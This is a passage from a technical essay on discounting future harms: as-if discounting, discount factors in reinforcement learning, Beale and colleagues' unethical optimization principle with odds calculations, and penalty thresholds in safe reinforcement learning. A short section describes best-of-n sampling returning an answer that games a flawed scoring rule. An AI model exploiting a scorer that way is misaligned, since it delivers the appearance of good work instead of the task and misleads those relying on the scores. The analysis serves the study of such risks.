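Mogensen's defence has limits, several of which he sets out himself. A constant rate of 1.5% over 500 years would mean valuing one person alive today as much as 1,710 descendants. Since a descendant should count for at least as much as a stranger does now, we would also have to value one of our own over 1,710 living strangers, which he thinks too clannish. Kinship also gives no reason to favour strangers who live sooner over strangers who live later. Mogensen answers that humanity as a whole may have reasons that no individual has, because the next generation are the children of everyone now alive, taken together. This argument may suit a global climate treaty, but it is hard to see how a single company could use it to discount the illnesses of strangers downstream, to whom it is no more closely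 related in one decade than in another.

Beard and Kaczmarek also give fairness as a reason for a positive discount rate. Future billionaires may be much richer than present ones, so it may be unfair to expect people today to bear the cost of relieving future poverty. This is plausible for giving help, but a factory that poisons a river is causing the burden, and the wealth of later generations doesn't obviously excuse it. Another reason is the risk of extinction, which would end all later welfare. At Stern's rate of 0.1% a year for this risk, a harm in 50 years keeps 95% of its weight. Beard and Kaczmarek add that the discount may include only the background risk. If the choice itself makes extinction more likely, the decision-maker must count that as a harm and can't use it as a reason to care less about the future.

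The case for a low δ therefore seems strong when the harm is an injury to a stranger. But not everyone accepts even that uncertainty should be handled with separate probabilities. In *Discounting for Epistemic Reasons*, Woo (2013) argues against Parfit that the possibility of radical social change makes it rational to discount the welfare of future generations.

### Neglecting distant harm without a discount rate

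An agent can treat later harms as small even if it cares about them fully. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) gives the example of a driver who sees a pothole ahead and thinks it is small. By the time the driver realises it is large, it is too late to brake. The driver cared about the bump in advance but misjudged its size from a distance.

Their model turns this into a formula. A perfectly patient agent wants to know the value, u, of some future event. It starts with a prior, which is what it expects of events of that kind before looking at this one. The prior has an average of μ. The agent then simulates the event and gets an estimate that is right on average but noisy, and the variance of the noise (the square of its standard deviation) grows in proportion to how far away the event is. A sensible agent gives a noisy estimate less weight and moves back towards its prior.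 Averaged over the noise, its forecast is

μ + D(t)(u − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

The constant α is the yearly increase in the noise's variance, divided by the variance of the true values. If μ is zero, the forecast is u multiplied by D(t), which has the same form as the hyperbolic weight. With α at 0.1, the agent then expects, on average, that a £100 harm will cost £50 if it is 10 years away and £17 if it is 50 years away. Gabaix and Laibson call this "as-if" discounting because an observer who saw only the agent's choices might conclude that it was impatient.

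Unlike a true discount, which shrinks values towards zero, the formula pulls forecasts towards μ, which needn't be zero. If the agent knows from experience that dumping waste costs £60 on average, it will expect a £100 harm 50 years away to cost about £67, which is too low but still substantial. A favourable prior can make a distant harm look like a benefit, which an ordinary discount rate cannot do because it only makes losses smaller. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, α is 0.1 and events of the relevant kind are worth 1 on average. By their formula, an event that will do harm worth −1 looks neutral from ten years away and beneficial from further off.

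As-if discounting also calls for a different remedy. Gabaix and Laibson's agents reverse their decisions, as hyperbolic discounters do, but only because their information improves as the event approaches. They don't want to commit themselves in advance, since they expect their later judgement to be better. More experience or more time to think makes them act more patiently. The paper cites a study by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting in a foraging task with similar timing. If planning software neglected distant harms because it forecast them poorly, setting its discount rate to zero would change nothing. It would need better forecasts of those harms, or a prior based on similar cases that had already ended.

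### The discount factor in reinforcement learning

An economist who sets δ at 1.5% is making a claim about how much future welfare matters, and other people can ask for a moral defence of it. Engineers often choose the discount factor in reinforcement learning for technical reasons, although it may look like the same claim.

One reason to discount future rewards is that it keeps their total finite. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, and another earns 2. Both totals are infinite, so adding up the rewards doesn't show which policy is better. With a discount factor β of 0.99, the totals are 100 and 200. In general, if no reward exceeds R, the discounted total can't exceed R/(1 − β). This is partly why the standard methods for estimating long-run reward converge, meaning that their repeated estimates settle on an answer. Fedus and colleagues note that the size of β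 also helps to keep learning stable, and that researchers have come to treat it as a hyperparameter, a setting they adjust to make training work well.

An engineer may therefore choose a β of 0.99 while caring just as much about a penalty next year as about one today, but the trained agent will behave according to that β. Fedus and colleagues point out that the choice of β imposes an effective horizon, and that the agent neglects rewards far beyond it. The horizon is roughly 100 steps for a β of 0.99. A penalty 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%.

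How long that is in practice depends on the length of a step. With a β of 0.99, a penalty one year away keeps 99% of its weight if the agent acts once a year, but less than 3% if it acts once a day. An engineer who copied the setting from the first system to the second would raise the yearly discount rate from about 1% to more than 360% without having decided to give the future less weight.

The exponential form is a convention too. Fedus and colleagues built an agent that learns several estimates of long-run reward at once, each with its own β, and combines them to approximate hyperbolic discounting. They also found that learning over several horizons often improved a strong Atari-playing program, even without hyperbolic discounting. That is a good engineering reason to change how an agent discounts, unrelated to how much anyone thinks the future matters.

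## Why picking the best-looking option favours unethical ones

The unethical optimization principle rests on four premises:

1. The optimiser scores each option by its apparent return, A, which leaves out the penalty, C.
2. Apart from the penalty, Red and Green options have the same distribution of returns.
3. The optimiser draws a large number of options, S, independently and at random from the strategy space.
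4. It adopts the option with the highest A.

From these, Beale and colleagues conclude that the adopted option is more likely to be Red than an option picked at random. They also calculate how much more likely, which varies enormously with the shape of the distribution.

### How leaving out the penalty raises the score

Rearranging the equation T = A − C + Q gives:

A = (T − Q) + C

The expression in brackets is what an option earns after any penalty, ignoring forecasting errors. By premise 2, it has the same distribution for Red and Green options. Red options therefore score higher on average by the average penalty, which is the mean advantage, Δ.

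Red scores usually vary more too, because penalties differ from one Red option to the next. The spread advantage, γ, is the fraction by which the standard deviation of Red scores exceeds that of Green scores. Suppose an insurer's fair pricing rules earn £30 per customer on average, with a standard deviation of £5, and discriminatory rules have the same average and standard deviation after penalties. The penalties average £2.50, with a standard deviation of £3.30, and are unrelated to what the discriminatory rules earn after penalties. Discriminatory rules then score £32.50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(5² + 3.3²), or about £6. Δ is therefore 0.5 Green standard deviations, and γ is 0.2.

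Even with these seemingly small advantages, the best discriminatory rule will typically score about £52 and the best fair one about £49 if the software compares 1,000 discriminatory rules with 9,000 fair ones and the scores follow normal distributions.

### The unethical odds ratio

Beale and colleagues measure the effect by comparing odds. If p is the probability that the chosen option is Red, the unethical odds ratio is:

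Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

An Υ of 1 means that the optimiser picks Red options no more often than a random choice would. In the earlier example, where a 5% share of Red options became a 35% chance of picking one, Υ is 10. It multiplies the odds from 5/95, or about 0.053, to about 0.53, which is a probability of 0.53/1.53, or about 35%. If only 1% of the options are Red, the same Υ gives a probability of about 9%.

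### Counting the options above a high score

We find the size of Υ by counting how many options of each kind score above some high value, x. The expected number of Red ones is ηS multiplied by the probability that a Red option scores above x. The expected number of Green ones is (1 − η)S multiplied by the probability that a Green option does. Dividing the first number by the second cancels S and leaves the base odds, η/(1 − η), multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. A larger search matters only because it raises the winning score, and the ratio of the probabilities may be different at higher scores.

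The table gives the expected counts for 10,000 options, 10% of them Red, when returns are normally distributed and Red options have a mean 0.5 higher than Green ones but the same spread. Scores are in standard deviations above the Green average.

| Score above | Green options | Red options | Red share | Odds relative to base odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any score | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1,428 | 309 | 18% | 1.9 |
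| 2 | 205 | 67 | 25% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 6.2 | 34% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 45% | 7.3 |

A formula explains the pattern. The height of the normal curve at x is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Moving the curve to the right by Δ changes this to e^(−(x − Δ)²/2), and dividing the Red height by the Green height gives:

e^(Δx − Δ²/2)

This is how many times the base odds the odds of being Red are for an option that scores exactly x. The table gives the odds for all options scoring above x, which are slightly higher. The best of the 10,000 options typically scores about 3.9, where the formula gives 6.2, so the chance that it is Red is about 41%.

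Because Δx grows as x rises, Υ has no upper limit, and the chance of a Red winner approaches certainty as the number of options grows, but very slowly. Going from ten thousand options to a million raises the typical top score only from 3.9 to about 5.0, and the chance of a Red winner to about 54%. That chance is about 69% with a billion options and about 79% with a trillion.

A spread advantage has a stronger effect than a mean advantage in large searches. If Red options have the same average as Green ones but γ is 0.2, the ratio of the two curves contains x² instead of x. At a score of 2, the odds that an option is Red are 1.5 times the base odds, which is less than with the mean advantage. At a score of 5, they are 38 times the base odds, compared with 11 times for the mean advantage. With a million options, the chance of a Red winner is about 86%.

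Finding such figures does not require generating a trillion options. If F(x) is the probability that a random Green option scores below x, the probability that all n Green options do is F(x)ⁿ. Beale and colleagues provide a short program that uses this fact. It draws the best Red score directly from the distribution of the maximum, calculates the probability that every Green option scores below it, and averages that probability over 100,000 draws.

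### Small searches

The effect is limited when an optimiser compares only a few options, because it can't pick a Red option that it never examined. The chance of a Red winner therefore can't exceed the chance that at least one of the S options examined is Red, which is 1 − (1 − η)^S. For example, if a program drafts five plans and keeps the best, and each plan has a 5% chance of being unethical, the program will choose an unethical plan at most 23% of the time.

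*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about best-of-n sampling, in which a language model drafts n answers and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. This method can only return answers the model could already produce, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces that exploit and on the number of drafts.

Drafting more answers can quickly raise the chance of returning a bad one, as an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows. A model can give three answers, and the worst comes up 2% of the time. That answer has a true acceptability of 0.4 but gets the highest score, 0.64, because the scoring rule also rewards an irrelevant feature. The best answer has a true acceptability of 0.9 but scores 0.62. The example was written for a different method of optimisation,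 but best-of-n sampling would return the worst answer whenever the model drafted it, which would happen 18% of the time with ten drafts and 87% of the time with a hundred. A lead of 0.02 is enough because each answer always gets the same score.

### Thin tails and fat tails

The tail of a normal distribution thins faster and faster, so even a small shift causes a large proportional change in the number of options at the far end. The tail of an exponential distribution thins at a constant rate, and the probability of scoring above x is e^(−x). A mean advantage then multiplies the number of Red options above any high score by e^Δ. If Δ is 0.5, this factor is 1.65 however many options the optimiser compares, so when 10% of the options are Red, the optimiser has about a 15% chance of picking one. The effect of a spread advantage still grows with the score. If γ is 0.2, the number of Red options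 above x increases by a factor of e^(x/6), which is 4.5 at a score of 9 and 10 at a score of 14.

The Pareto distribution has a fat tail, in which the probability of scoring above x is x^(−ν). The index ν is the power at which the tail thins, so a lower ν means a fatter tail. Stretching the Red scores by a factor of 1 + γ changes the probability to (1 + γ)^ν × x^(−ν). The ratio of Red to Green is now the same at every high score:

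Υ = (1 + γ)^ν

If unethical options have no mean advantage, a larger search doesn't change this ratio. Beale and colleagues calculate that when ν is 7, Υ is about 1.4 if γ is 0.05 and about 17 if γ is 0.5. A fat tail therefore keeps the effect finite but doesn't guarantee that it is small.

A mean advantage alone has no effect in the Pareto limit, because it adds the same fixed amount to every score while the winning score keeps growing. If ν is 3 and Δ is 0.5, the shift increases the number of Red options scoring above 10 by 17%, but the number scoring above 100 by only 1.5%. A spread advantage adds more to higher scores, so its effect doesn't shrink like this.

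The next table shows how Υ behaves as the number of options grows without limit. Returns are log-normal if their logarithm follows a normal distribution.

| Distribution of returns | Mean advantage only | Spread advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Has an upper limit | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| Normal | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| Exponential | Settles at e^Δ | Grows without limit |
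| Log-normal | Falls back to 1 | Grows without limit |
| Pareto or Student t, with index ν | Falls back to 1 | Settles at (1 + γ)^ν |

Beale and colleagues state in their abstract that the chance of an unethical choice approaches certainty unless returns are fat-tailed. By their own calculations, this is too strong for exponential and log-normal returns, where the chance approaches certainty only if unethical options also have a spread advantage. They also go too far in their advice to owners and regulators, where they write that if returns aren't fat-tailed, the top options are likely to be unethical whatever the value of η. That describes the limit, but with normal returns, 10,000 options and a mean advantage of 0.5, a 1% share of Red options gives only about a 6% chance of a Red winner.

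All these results assume that the Red distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of the Green one. If one colour's returns had a fatter tail than the other's, the option picked from a large enough search would almost certainly be of that colour.

The stretched-copy assumption also doesn't follow from premise 2, which matters a great deal when tails are fat. Suppose the penalty on a Red option is never more than £100 and is unrelated to the rest of its return. Leaving it out raises the standard deviation of Red scores, so γ appears to be positive. But £100 makes little difference among options that score in the tens of thousands, so Υ falls back to 1 as the search grows. For Υ to settle at (1 + γ)^ν, the missing penalty must grow roughly in proportion to the return, as it might with fines set as a percentage of profits but wouldn't with fixed fines. If returns are normal, however, leaving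 out even a capped penalty makes Υ grow without limit.

### What the simulation found

Beale and colleagues also ran their simulation for cases where Red options have an advantage, with 10,000 options, a tenth of them Red. They used normal returns and Student t returns with 12 and four degrees of freedom. With 12, the Student t distribution looks much like a normal distribution in the middle but has a fat tail with an index of 12. With four, the tail is much fatter. The table gives the percentage of searches in which a Red option won.

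| Advantage of Red options | Normal | Student t, 12 degrees | Student t, 4 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.7% |
| Δ = 0.5 | 41.4% | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| γ = 0.2 | 54.0% | 33.7% | 17.9% |
| Both | 86.8% | 50.1% | 20.7% |

With both advantages, Υ is about 59 for normal returns, 9 for the thinner-tailed Student t, and 2.3 for the fatter-tailed one. (Part of the difference arises because the Student t distributions have larger standard deviations, which makes a Δ of 0.5 a smaller advantage.) An owner who wants to predict the risk therefore needs to know the shape of the tail, which is hard to learn from data because extreme returns are rare. An analyst could easily mistake returns that follow Student t with 12 degrees of freedom for normal ones, and so expect a Red winner 87% of the time when the true figure is 50%.

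The formulas for the limit can also be inaccurate for a search of only 10,000 options. With 12 degrees of freedom and a γ of 0.2, the limit for the chance of a Red winner is about 50%, but 10,000 options give 33.7%. A mean advantage should have no effect in the limit, but with 10,000 options it doubles the chance to 20.4%. The limit is more accurate for the fatter tail with four degrees of freedom. For a γ of 0.2, the formula from Beale and colleagues gives 19%, close to the 17.9% they observed. They report the limit as about 15%, which appears to be a slip.

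### Does wrongdoing pay before penalties?

The simulation shows what follows from a given Δ and γ, but not whether real unethical options have such advantages. That depends on premise 2, which Beale and colleagues state as a condition but don't defend in detail. If Red and Green options earn the same after penalties, Red ones must earn more before them. But one could just as well assume that they earn the same before penalties. In that case their apparent returns have the same distribution, Δ and γ are zero, and the optimiser picks Red options only as often as it would by chance. It still loses money for its owner whenever it picks one, because it hasn't allowed for the penalty.

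Premise 2 is easiest to defend in financial markets. An investment that might bring legal trouble has to offer a higher return to attract buyers who know about the risk, so its price may roughly compensate for the expected penalty. No such market determines how much an insurer's pricing rules earn. A discriminatory rule might earn more by exploiting customers who don't shop around, or it might drive good customers away.

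If wrongdoing is usually unprofitable even before penalties, Δ is negative and the search favours ethical options. Suppose returns are normal with equal spreads, 10% of the usual 10,000 options are Red, and Red options score half a standard deviation lower on average. An optimiser with no information about ethics would then pick a Red option about 1.5% of the time, compared with 10% for random choice.

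A spread advantage can reverse this. If the same Red options also have a γ of 0.2, they become over-represented among scores more than 2.5 standard deviations above the Green average, and one of them scores highest about 19% of the time. In general, the two effects cancel at a score of −Δ/γ, and the spread advantage is the larger effect above it. Evidence that the average fraud loses money, or that most forms of discrimination are bad for business, therefore doesn't refute the principle. The principle depends on whether the most profitable unethical options beat the most profitable ethical ones, and a few very lucrative frauds could be enough for that.

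Spread can also come from poor information. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models a decision-maker who selects the best candidates from two groups. The estimates of quality are right on average but noisier for one group, which the decision-maker doesn't know. If the groups are equally good, the one with noisier estimates will supply more of the very highest estimates, so a strict enough selection will favour it. According to the paper, estimates may be noisier for a group that has supplied few candidates in the past, because there is less data about it.

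The same could happen to an insurer that had rarely used names to set prices. Its forecasts for name-based rules would be less reliable, so some rules would look excellent by luck. The same effect can also favour Green options. When the dishonest practice is familiar and the honest alternative is new, the Green forecasts are noisier, and the optimiser will tend to pick a Green option whose return it has overestimated.

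### Options that resemble one another

Under premise 3, each option's return is drawn independently, but similar options tend to have similar returns. A pricing rule that adds £20 to certain quotes will earn almost the same as one that adds £20.01. A search of 10,000 such rules may therefore be no more varied than a search of a few hundred unrelated ones.

Beale and colleagues suggest estimating the number of "equivalent independent" options. For each pair of options, they define χ as the probability, in the limit of very high scores, that one option scores that high if the other does. The pair counts as roughly 2 − χ independent options, which is one if they always reach extreme scores together and two if they do so only by coincidence. An analyst can estimate χ for options at various distances from each other and find the distance at which it drops to about zero. Options at least that far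 apart can count as independent.

To illustrate the method, they generated 1,001 independent normal scores, placed them at the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, and joined them with straight lines, which gave infinitely many options. When they measured the scores at intervals of 0.1, the dependence between extreme scores became negligible beyond a distance of about 1. An optimiser that compared all 10,000 or so points on that grid would therefore be comparing the equivalent of about a thousand independent options.

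How much this matters depends on the tail of the return distribution. With normal returns and a mean advantage of 0.5, the chance of a Red winner is 41% for 10,000 independent options, about 34% for 1,000, and about 27% for 100. With Pareto returns and only a spread advantage, the chance barely changes, because Υ doesn't depend on the number of options. The method also needs a sensible measure of the distance between options, and it assumes that dependence is similar across the whole strategy space. Beale and colleagues don't expect that assumption to be true of real strategy spaces.

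Resemblance between options can also change the effective share that are Red. Suppose the insurer's 1,000 discriminatory rules are minor variants of ten basic tricks, while its 9,000 fair rules are all quite different. Then only about 0.1% of the independent options are Red, rather than 10%, which makes the search much safer. If instead the fair rules resemble each other, the effective share of Red options rises and the search is more dangerous.

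Resemblance between Red and Green options can make the conclusion stronger than Beale and colleagues' own. If they are right to presume that a small unethical change could make any ethical strategy more profitable, the best ethical strategy always has a similar Red variant that scores slightly higher. An optimiser that searches thoroughly enough to find this variant will always choose a Red option, whether the tail is thin or fat. The probabilities in the simulation don't apply here because they assume that Red and Green scores are independent. The stronger conclusion depends entirely on whether the presumption is true of the very best ethical strategies.

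### Inspecting the top scorers

The result also suggests looking for unethical options among those with the highest apparent returns. Checking every option by hand may be impractical, but an inspector can rank a large sample by apparent return and check only the top k. In Beale and colleagues' simulation with normal returns and both advantages, the top 200 of 10,000 options included about 77 Red ones on average, compared with about 20 expected in a random 200. These are also the Red options the optimiser is most likely to adopt.

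Robert MacKay, one of the paper's authors, said in Dunning's article that inspecting such strategies should show how to modify the search to avoid them in future. His co-author Anthony Davison said in EPFL's announcement that a large strategy space can itself be expected to contain disproportionately many unethical strategies. The paper claims this only for the top-ranked options, which matters to anyone deciding which strategies to inspect.

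Inspectors can also use the top options to estimate η, the share of Red options in the whole space. If p_k is the proportion of Red options among the top k, the estimate is:

η ≈ p_k / [(1 − p_k)Υ + p_k]

Suppose an inspector finds that 70 of the top 200 pricing rules are discriminatory, and that Υ is 10. The estimate is 0.35/(0.65 × 10 + 0.35), or about 5%. The inspector needs a value for Υ first, and Υ depends on Δ, γ and the tail. Beale and colleagues say that someone will generally have to classify more options by hand to estimate Δ and γ reasonably well.

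Even with the correct Υ, the formula can be badly wrong, because Υ describes the single best option while p_k describes the top k. In the simulation with normal returns and both advantages, the best option was Red 86.8% of the time, but only 38.6% of the top 200 were Red. Putting 38.6% and the true Υ of 59 into the formula gives an estimate of about 1% for η, the proportion of options that are unethical, when the true figure was 10%.

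Beale and colleagues offer a better way to estimate the chance that the winner is Red, using the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of how far values exceed a high threshold. The inspector fits this distribution to the Red and Green scores among the top k, with the same tail shape for both colours but a separate scale for each, then simulates which colour would produce the highest score. In the same set-up, this gave an average estimate of 90.3%, close to the true 86.8%. Using it in place of p_k would put η at about 14%. But Beale and colleagues warn that estimates from individual samples can vary a great deal, although checking 500 options instead of 200 reduces the variation.

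The inspection is also much less informative when tails are fat. One test, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%, checked whether the top 200 scores revealed any difference between Red and Green returns. With normal returns and both advantages, it detected the difference in 90% of samples. Detection fell to 33% with 12 degrees of freedom and to 5% with four, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. The real advantage matters less with four degrees of freedom, since a Red option won only about a fifth of the searches, but an inspector who found no difference couldn't conclude that none existed.

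Beale and colleagues say it would be "unwise to place much faith in the precision" of these estimates, and that the main point is to avoid "sailing close to the wind". A small error in γ can change the estimate of Υ considerably. If ν is 7 and an inspector puts γ at 0.2 when it is really 0.3, the estimate will be 3.6 instead of 6.3.

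## How the discount rate changes the choice

In the invented insurance example, software picks the discriminatory pricing rule over the fair one when the weight on the discriminatory rule's £10 expected penalty is below 40%. Because the penalty is five years away, this happens at any discount rate above about 18% a year. The software therefore picks the fair rule at a rate of 10% and the discriminatory one at 20%. When an optimiser compares thousands of options, raising its discount rate gradually raises the chance that it picks a Red one, with no single tipping point.

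### Adding a discount rate to the search

The calculation here extends the model from Beale and colleagues and is not one of their results. Suppose every Red option has a probability q of incurring a penalty L after t years. Let δ be the rate at which the owner ought to discount that penalty. For an injury to a stranger, δ is the rate of pure time preference, and for a fine it is closer to the return on investments. The optimiser discounts at ρ instead. It subtracts qLe^(−ρt) from the option's score when it should subtract qLe^(−δt), so the cost it fails to count is:

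Δ = qL(e^(−δt) − e^(−ρt))

The second premise of the original argument is that Red and Green options would have the same distribution of returns if the score counted the penalty correctly. If this also holds, Δ is the mean advantage of Red options, and the chance of a Red winner can be calculated as before. The table assumes normal returns, an expected penalty (qL) of 0.5 standard deviations, a delay of ten years and a δ of zero. The optimiser compares 10,000 options, 10% of them Red.

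| Discount rate, ρ | Weight on the penalty | Mean advantage, Δ | Chance of a Red choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 10% |
| 5% | 61% | 0.20 | 19% |
| 10% | 37% | 0.32 | 27% |
| 20% | 14% | 0.43 | 36% |
| Penalty ignored | 0% | 0.50 | 41% |

Beale and colleagues simulated the case in the bottom row. The formula e^(Δx − Δ²/2) gives a quick check of the three rows above it. The best of 10,000 options typically scores about 3.9, and at that score the formula multiplies the base odds of 1 to 9 by 2.1, 3.3 and 4.9, giving chances of 19%, 27% and 35%. The last figure is one percentage point too low because the winning score tends to be slightly above 3.9 when Red options have a larger advantage.

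Raising the discount rate has the most effect when the rate is low. Going from 0% to 5% raises the chance of a Red choice by nine percentage points, the same increase as going from 10% to 20%. Above 20%, further increases have little effect because the optimiser already ignores most of the penalty.

When δ is zero, only the product of the optimiser's discount rate and the delay before the penalty matters, so discounting at 5% for 20 years has the same effect as discounting at 10% for ten. At 5%, the chance of a Red choice is about 11% if the penalty arrives after one year and about 38% if it arrives after 50. A positive δ changes this pattern, because even a correct score then gives little weight to a penalty centuries away. If the owner should discount at 1% but the optimiser discounts at 10%, the uncounted cost is largest for penalties about 26 years away and smaller for later ones.

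At the same discount rate, a Red option is more likely to win when the agent searches more options. At 10% a year, the chance rises from 27% with ten thousand options to about 34% with a million. With normally distributed returns, it approaches 100% as the number of options grows whenever ρ is even slightly above δ, though the number needed may be extremely large.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

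The formula treats the gain from a Red option as immediate. If the gain arrived at the same time as the penalty, discounting would shrink both in the same proportion and couldn't change which was larger. If it arrived after the penalty, discounting would shrink the gain more than the penalty and make the Red option less attractive.

The second premise also matters a great deal, though more for the level of risk than for the effect of the discount rate. If Red and Green options instead earn the same before penalties, an optimiser that counts the penalty in full scores Red options half a standard deviation lower and picks them in only about 1.5% of searches. It picks them in about 5% of searches at a discount rate of 10%, and in 10%, the rate expected by chance, if it ignores the penalty. The claim that optimisers pick unethical options more often than chance therefore depends on the second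 premise, but heavier discounting makes such picks more common even without it, as long as the gain comes early and the penalty late.

The calculation probably understates the benefit of counting even part of a penalty, because it gives every Red option the same one. In the earlier insurance figures, the standard deviation was £3.30 for penalties and £5 for returns after penalties. When the optimiser ignored the penalties, Red options had a Δ of 0.5 and a γ of 0.2, and they won 87% of searches. If the optimiser instead counts half of each penalty, as it would with a discount rate of about 7% a year over ten years, Δ falls by half, to 0.25, but γ falls by almost three-quarters, to about 0.05. (The uncounted half has a standard deviation of £1.65, and √(5² + 1.65²) is £5.27, about 5% more than £5.) Red options then win a little over a third of searches.

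When returns have fat tails, the discount rate has a smaller effect. As before, a fixed penalty makes no difference in the limit. Suppose instead that the expected penalty is 20% of the option's return before penalties, and that returns follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 3. If δ is zero and the penalty arrives after ten years, the optimiser picks a Red option in about 13% of searches at a discount rate of 5%, 15% at 10%, and 18% if it ignores the penalty. These chances stay the same however many options it compares.

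An optimiser can also discount too little. If the owner should discount a fine at 5% but the software doesn't discount it at all, Δ is about −0.2, and the software picks a Red option in only about 5% of searches. It then rejects some Red options that would have earned more than any Green one, even after the fine. An owner who cared only about money would want to correct a rate that was too low as well as one that was too high.

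### How large a penalty must be to survive discounting

An agent that acts step by step may make a harm unavoidable long before it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car that is so close to a pedestrian, and moving so fast, that it will hit them even if the driver brakes at once. The paper calls such a state irrecoverable. A state is unsafe if it is irrecoverable or is itself a violation, such as the collision, and an action is unsafe if it leads to an unsafe state.

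They then work out what penalty will deter an agent that discounts. Suppose that the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, and that a violation follows at most H steps after any unsafe action. After a violation the agent is stuck, and its reward is −K at every step from then on. Every optimal action is safe if:

K > (r_max − r_min)/β^H − r_max

The proof compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that need follow a safe one.

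1. An unsafe action can earn at most r_max for H steps, followed by −K forever. With a discount factor of β, the total is at most [r_max(1 − β^H) − Kβ^H]/(1 − β).
2. After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever. It then earns at least r_min at every step, for a total of at least r_min/(1 − β).
3. The safe action is therefore better whenever r_max(1 − β^H) − Kβ^H is less than r_min, and rearranging this gives the condition on K.

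(Thomas and colleagues count H from the moment the agent enters the irrecoverable state, which is one step later than the action. Their published formula therefore needs one more power of β, a small correction when β is close to 1.)

The next table gives the smallest sufficient K when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Discount factor, β | Harm within 10 steps | Within 100 steps | Within 1,000 steps |
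|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 38,000 | More than 10^45 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.7 | 23,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.7 |

The penalty is modest if the harm arrives within the agent's effective horizon, which is about 10, 100 and 1,000 steps for the three discount factors, but it soon becomes very large for later harms. The agent incurs the penalty K at every step from the violation onward, so even a small K adds up. With β at 0.99, a K of 0.11 is equivalent to a single penalty of about 11 at the moment of the violation, and a K of 23,000 is equivalent to one of 2.3 million.

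Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step on an unsafe route that ends in a violation after 100 steps, or nothing on a safe one. With β at 0.99, the gains before the violation have a discounted total of about 63. If K is 1, the endless penalties that follow have a discounted total of about 37, so the agent takes the unsafe route. If K is 2, they total about 73, and it takes the safe route.

It takes a smaller penalty to deter an agent that has more reward to lose. If even the worst safe course earned 0.5 per step, and the best possible reward was still 1, ending the agent's rewards would be enough to deter harms within 68 steps, without any added penalty. Some standard test tasks for simulated robots give a constant bonus for staying upright, which has this effect. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus from their tests so that the task reward didn't already contain the safety goal.

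Those tests used four simulated robots that earned rewards for moving forwards. Falling over counted as a violation for three of them, and touching the ground with its head for the fourth. The agent learned a model of how its body moved, then used it to simulate ten steps ahead from situations it had already been in. The program set K by the formula above, using the highest and lowest rewards seen so far and a β of 0.99. The program matched or beat several existing safe-learning methods that didn't use such a model, with a fraction of their violations. Some violations remained because the lemma concerns an agent that has already found the best policy, and this one was still learning. When Thomas and colleagues raised K by hand, violations fell further but the robots learned to move more slowly.

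### A penalty paid once

A fine is usually a single payment. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for a penalty that the agent incurs once, when it fails. They weight a reward t units of time away by e^(−t/τ). They call τ a "discount rate", but a larger τ means a more patient agent, so the discount rate ρ is 1/τ.

Their argument divides the possible states into those from which the agent can avoid failure forever and those from which it can't. Let T_f be the longest it can take to fail from one of these doomed states, R the highest reward per unit of time available there, and V the least that the best safe course is worth from any state that isn't doomed. An agent in a doomed state can earn rewards worth at most Rτ(1 − e^(−T_f/τ)) before it fails. It then pays the penalty, P, which has a weight of at least e^(−T_f/τ). No optimal agent will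 enter a doomed state if the rewards minus the penalty come to less than V, and this is certain if:

P > (Rτ − V)e^(T_f/τ) − Rτ

A large enough finite penalty always exists, provided T_f is finite. The term e^(T_f/τ) is one divided by the weight on a penalty that arrives as late as possible. For a harm 50 years away, it is about 12 at a discount rate of 5% a year and about 22,000 at 20%.

An agent that never fails never incurs the penalty, so a larger penalty doesn't change how the agent ranks the safe courses. Massiani and colleagues therefore conclude that any penalty above the threshold leads to the best safe course for the original task. They add that very large penalties may cause numerical problems or poor exploration when a program has to learn its values from data.

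One of their examples shows how the threshold changes as the agent becomes more patient. A robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can rest without further loss. If it drives off the near edge instead, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, then breaks. Crossing the shelf takes five units of time and falling takes one. With these values, their formula gives these thresholds for the penalty on breaking.

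| Patience, τ | Smallest penalty that keeps the robot on the shelf |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,405 |
| 0.2 | 59 |
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 5.4 |
| No discounting | 6 |

An impatient robot gives little weight to the crash. A very patient one gives the crash full weight, but does the same for the reward lost on the long drive to safety, so the crash penalty needed to make it choose safety rises again. Without discounting, the drive reduces the total reward by 5 and the fall adds 1, so the crash penalty must exceed 6. This rise is small here compared with the danger of impatience, but it would be larger if safety took longer to reach.

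The choice depends on the rewards as well as the discount rate. Massiani and colleagues also simulate a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, using a discount factor of 0.6, which gives very little weight to the distant future. If the designer rewards the satellite only for settling into the intended orbit, any penalty above zero for failure keeps it safe wherever safety is possible. If the designer instead rewards it for being near the right altitude at any speed, which might well seem a helpful simplification, the penalty must be about 111, because a satellite moving too fast to avoid failure still collects rewards as it passes through. The designer could make the satellite safer by raising the penalty to that level or by no longer rewarding states that lead to failure.

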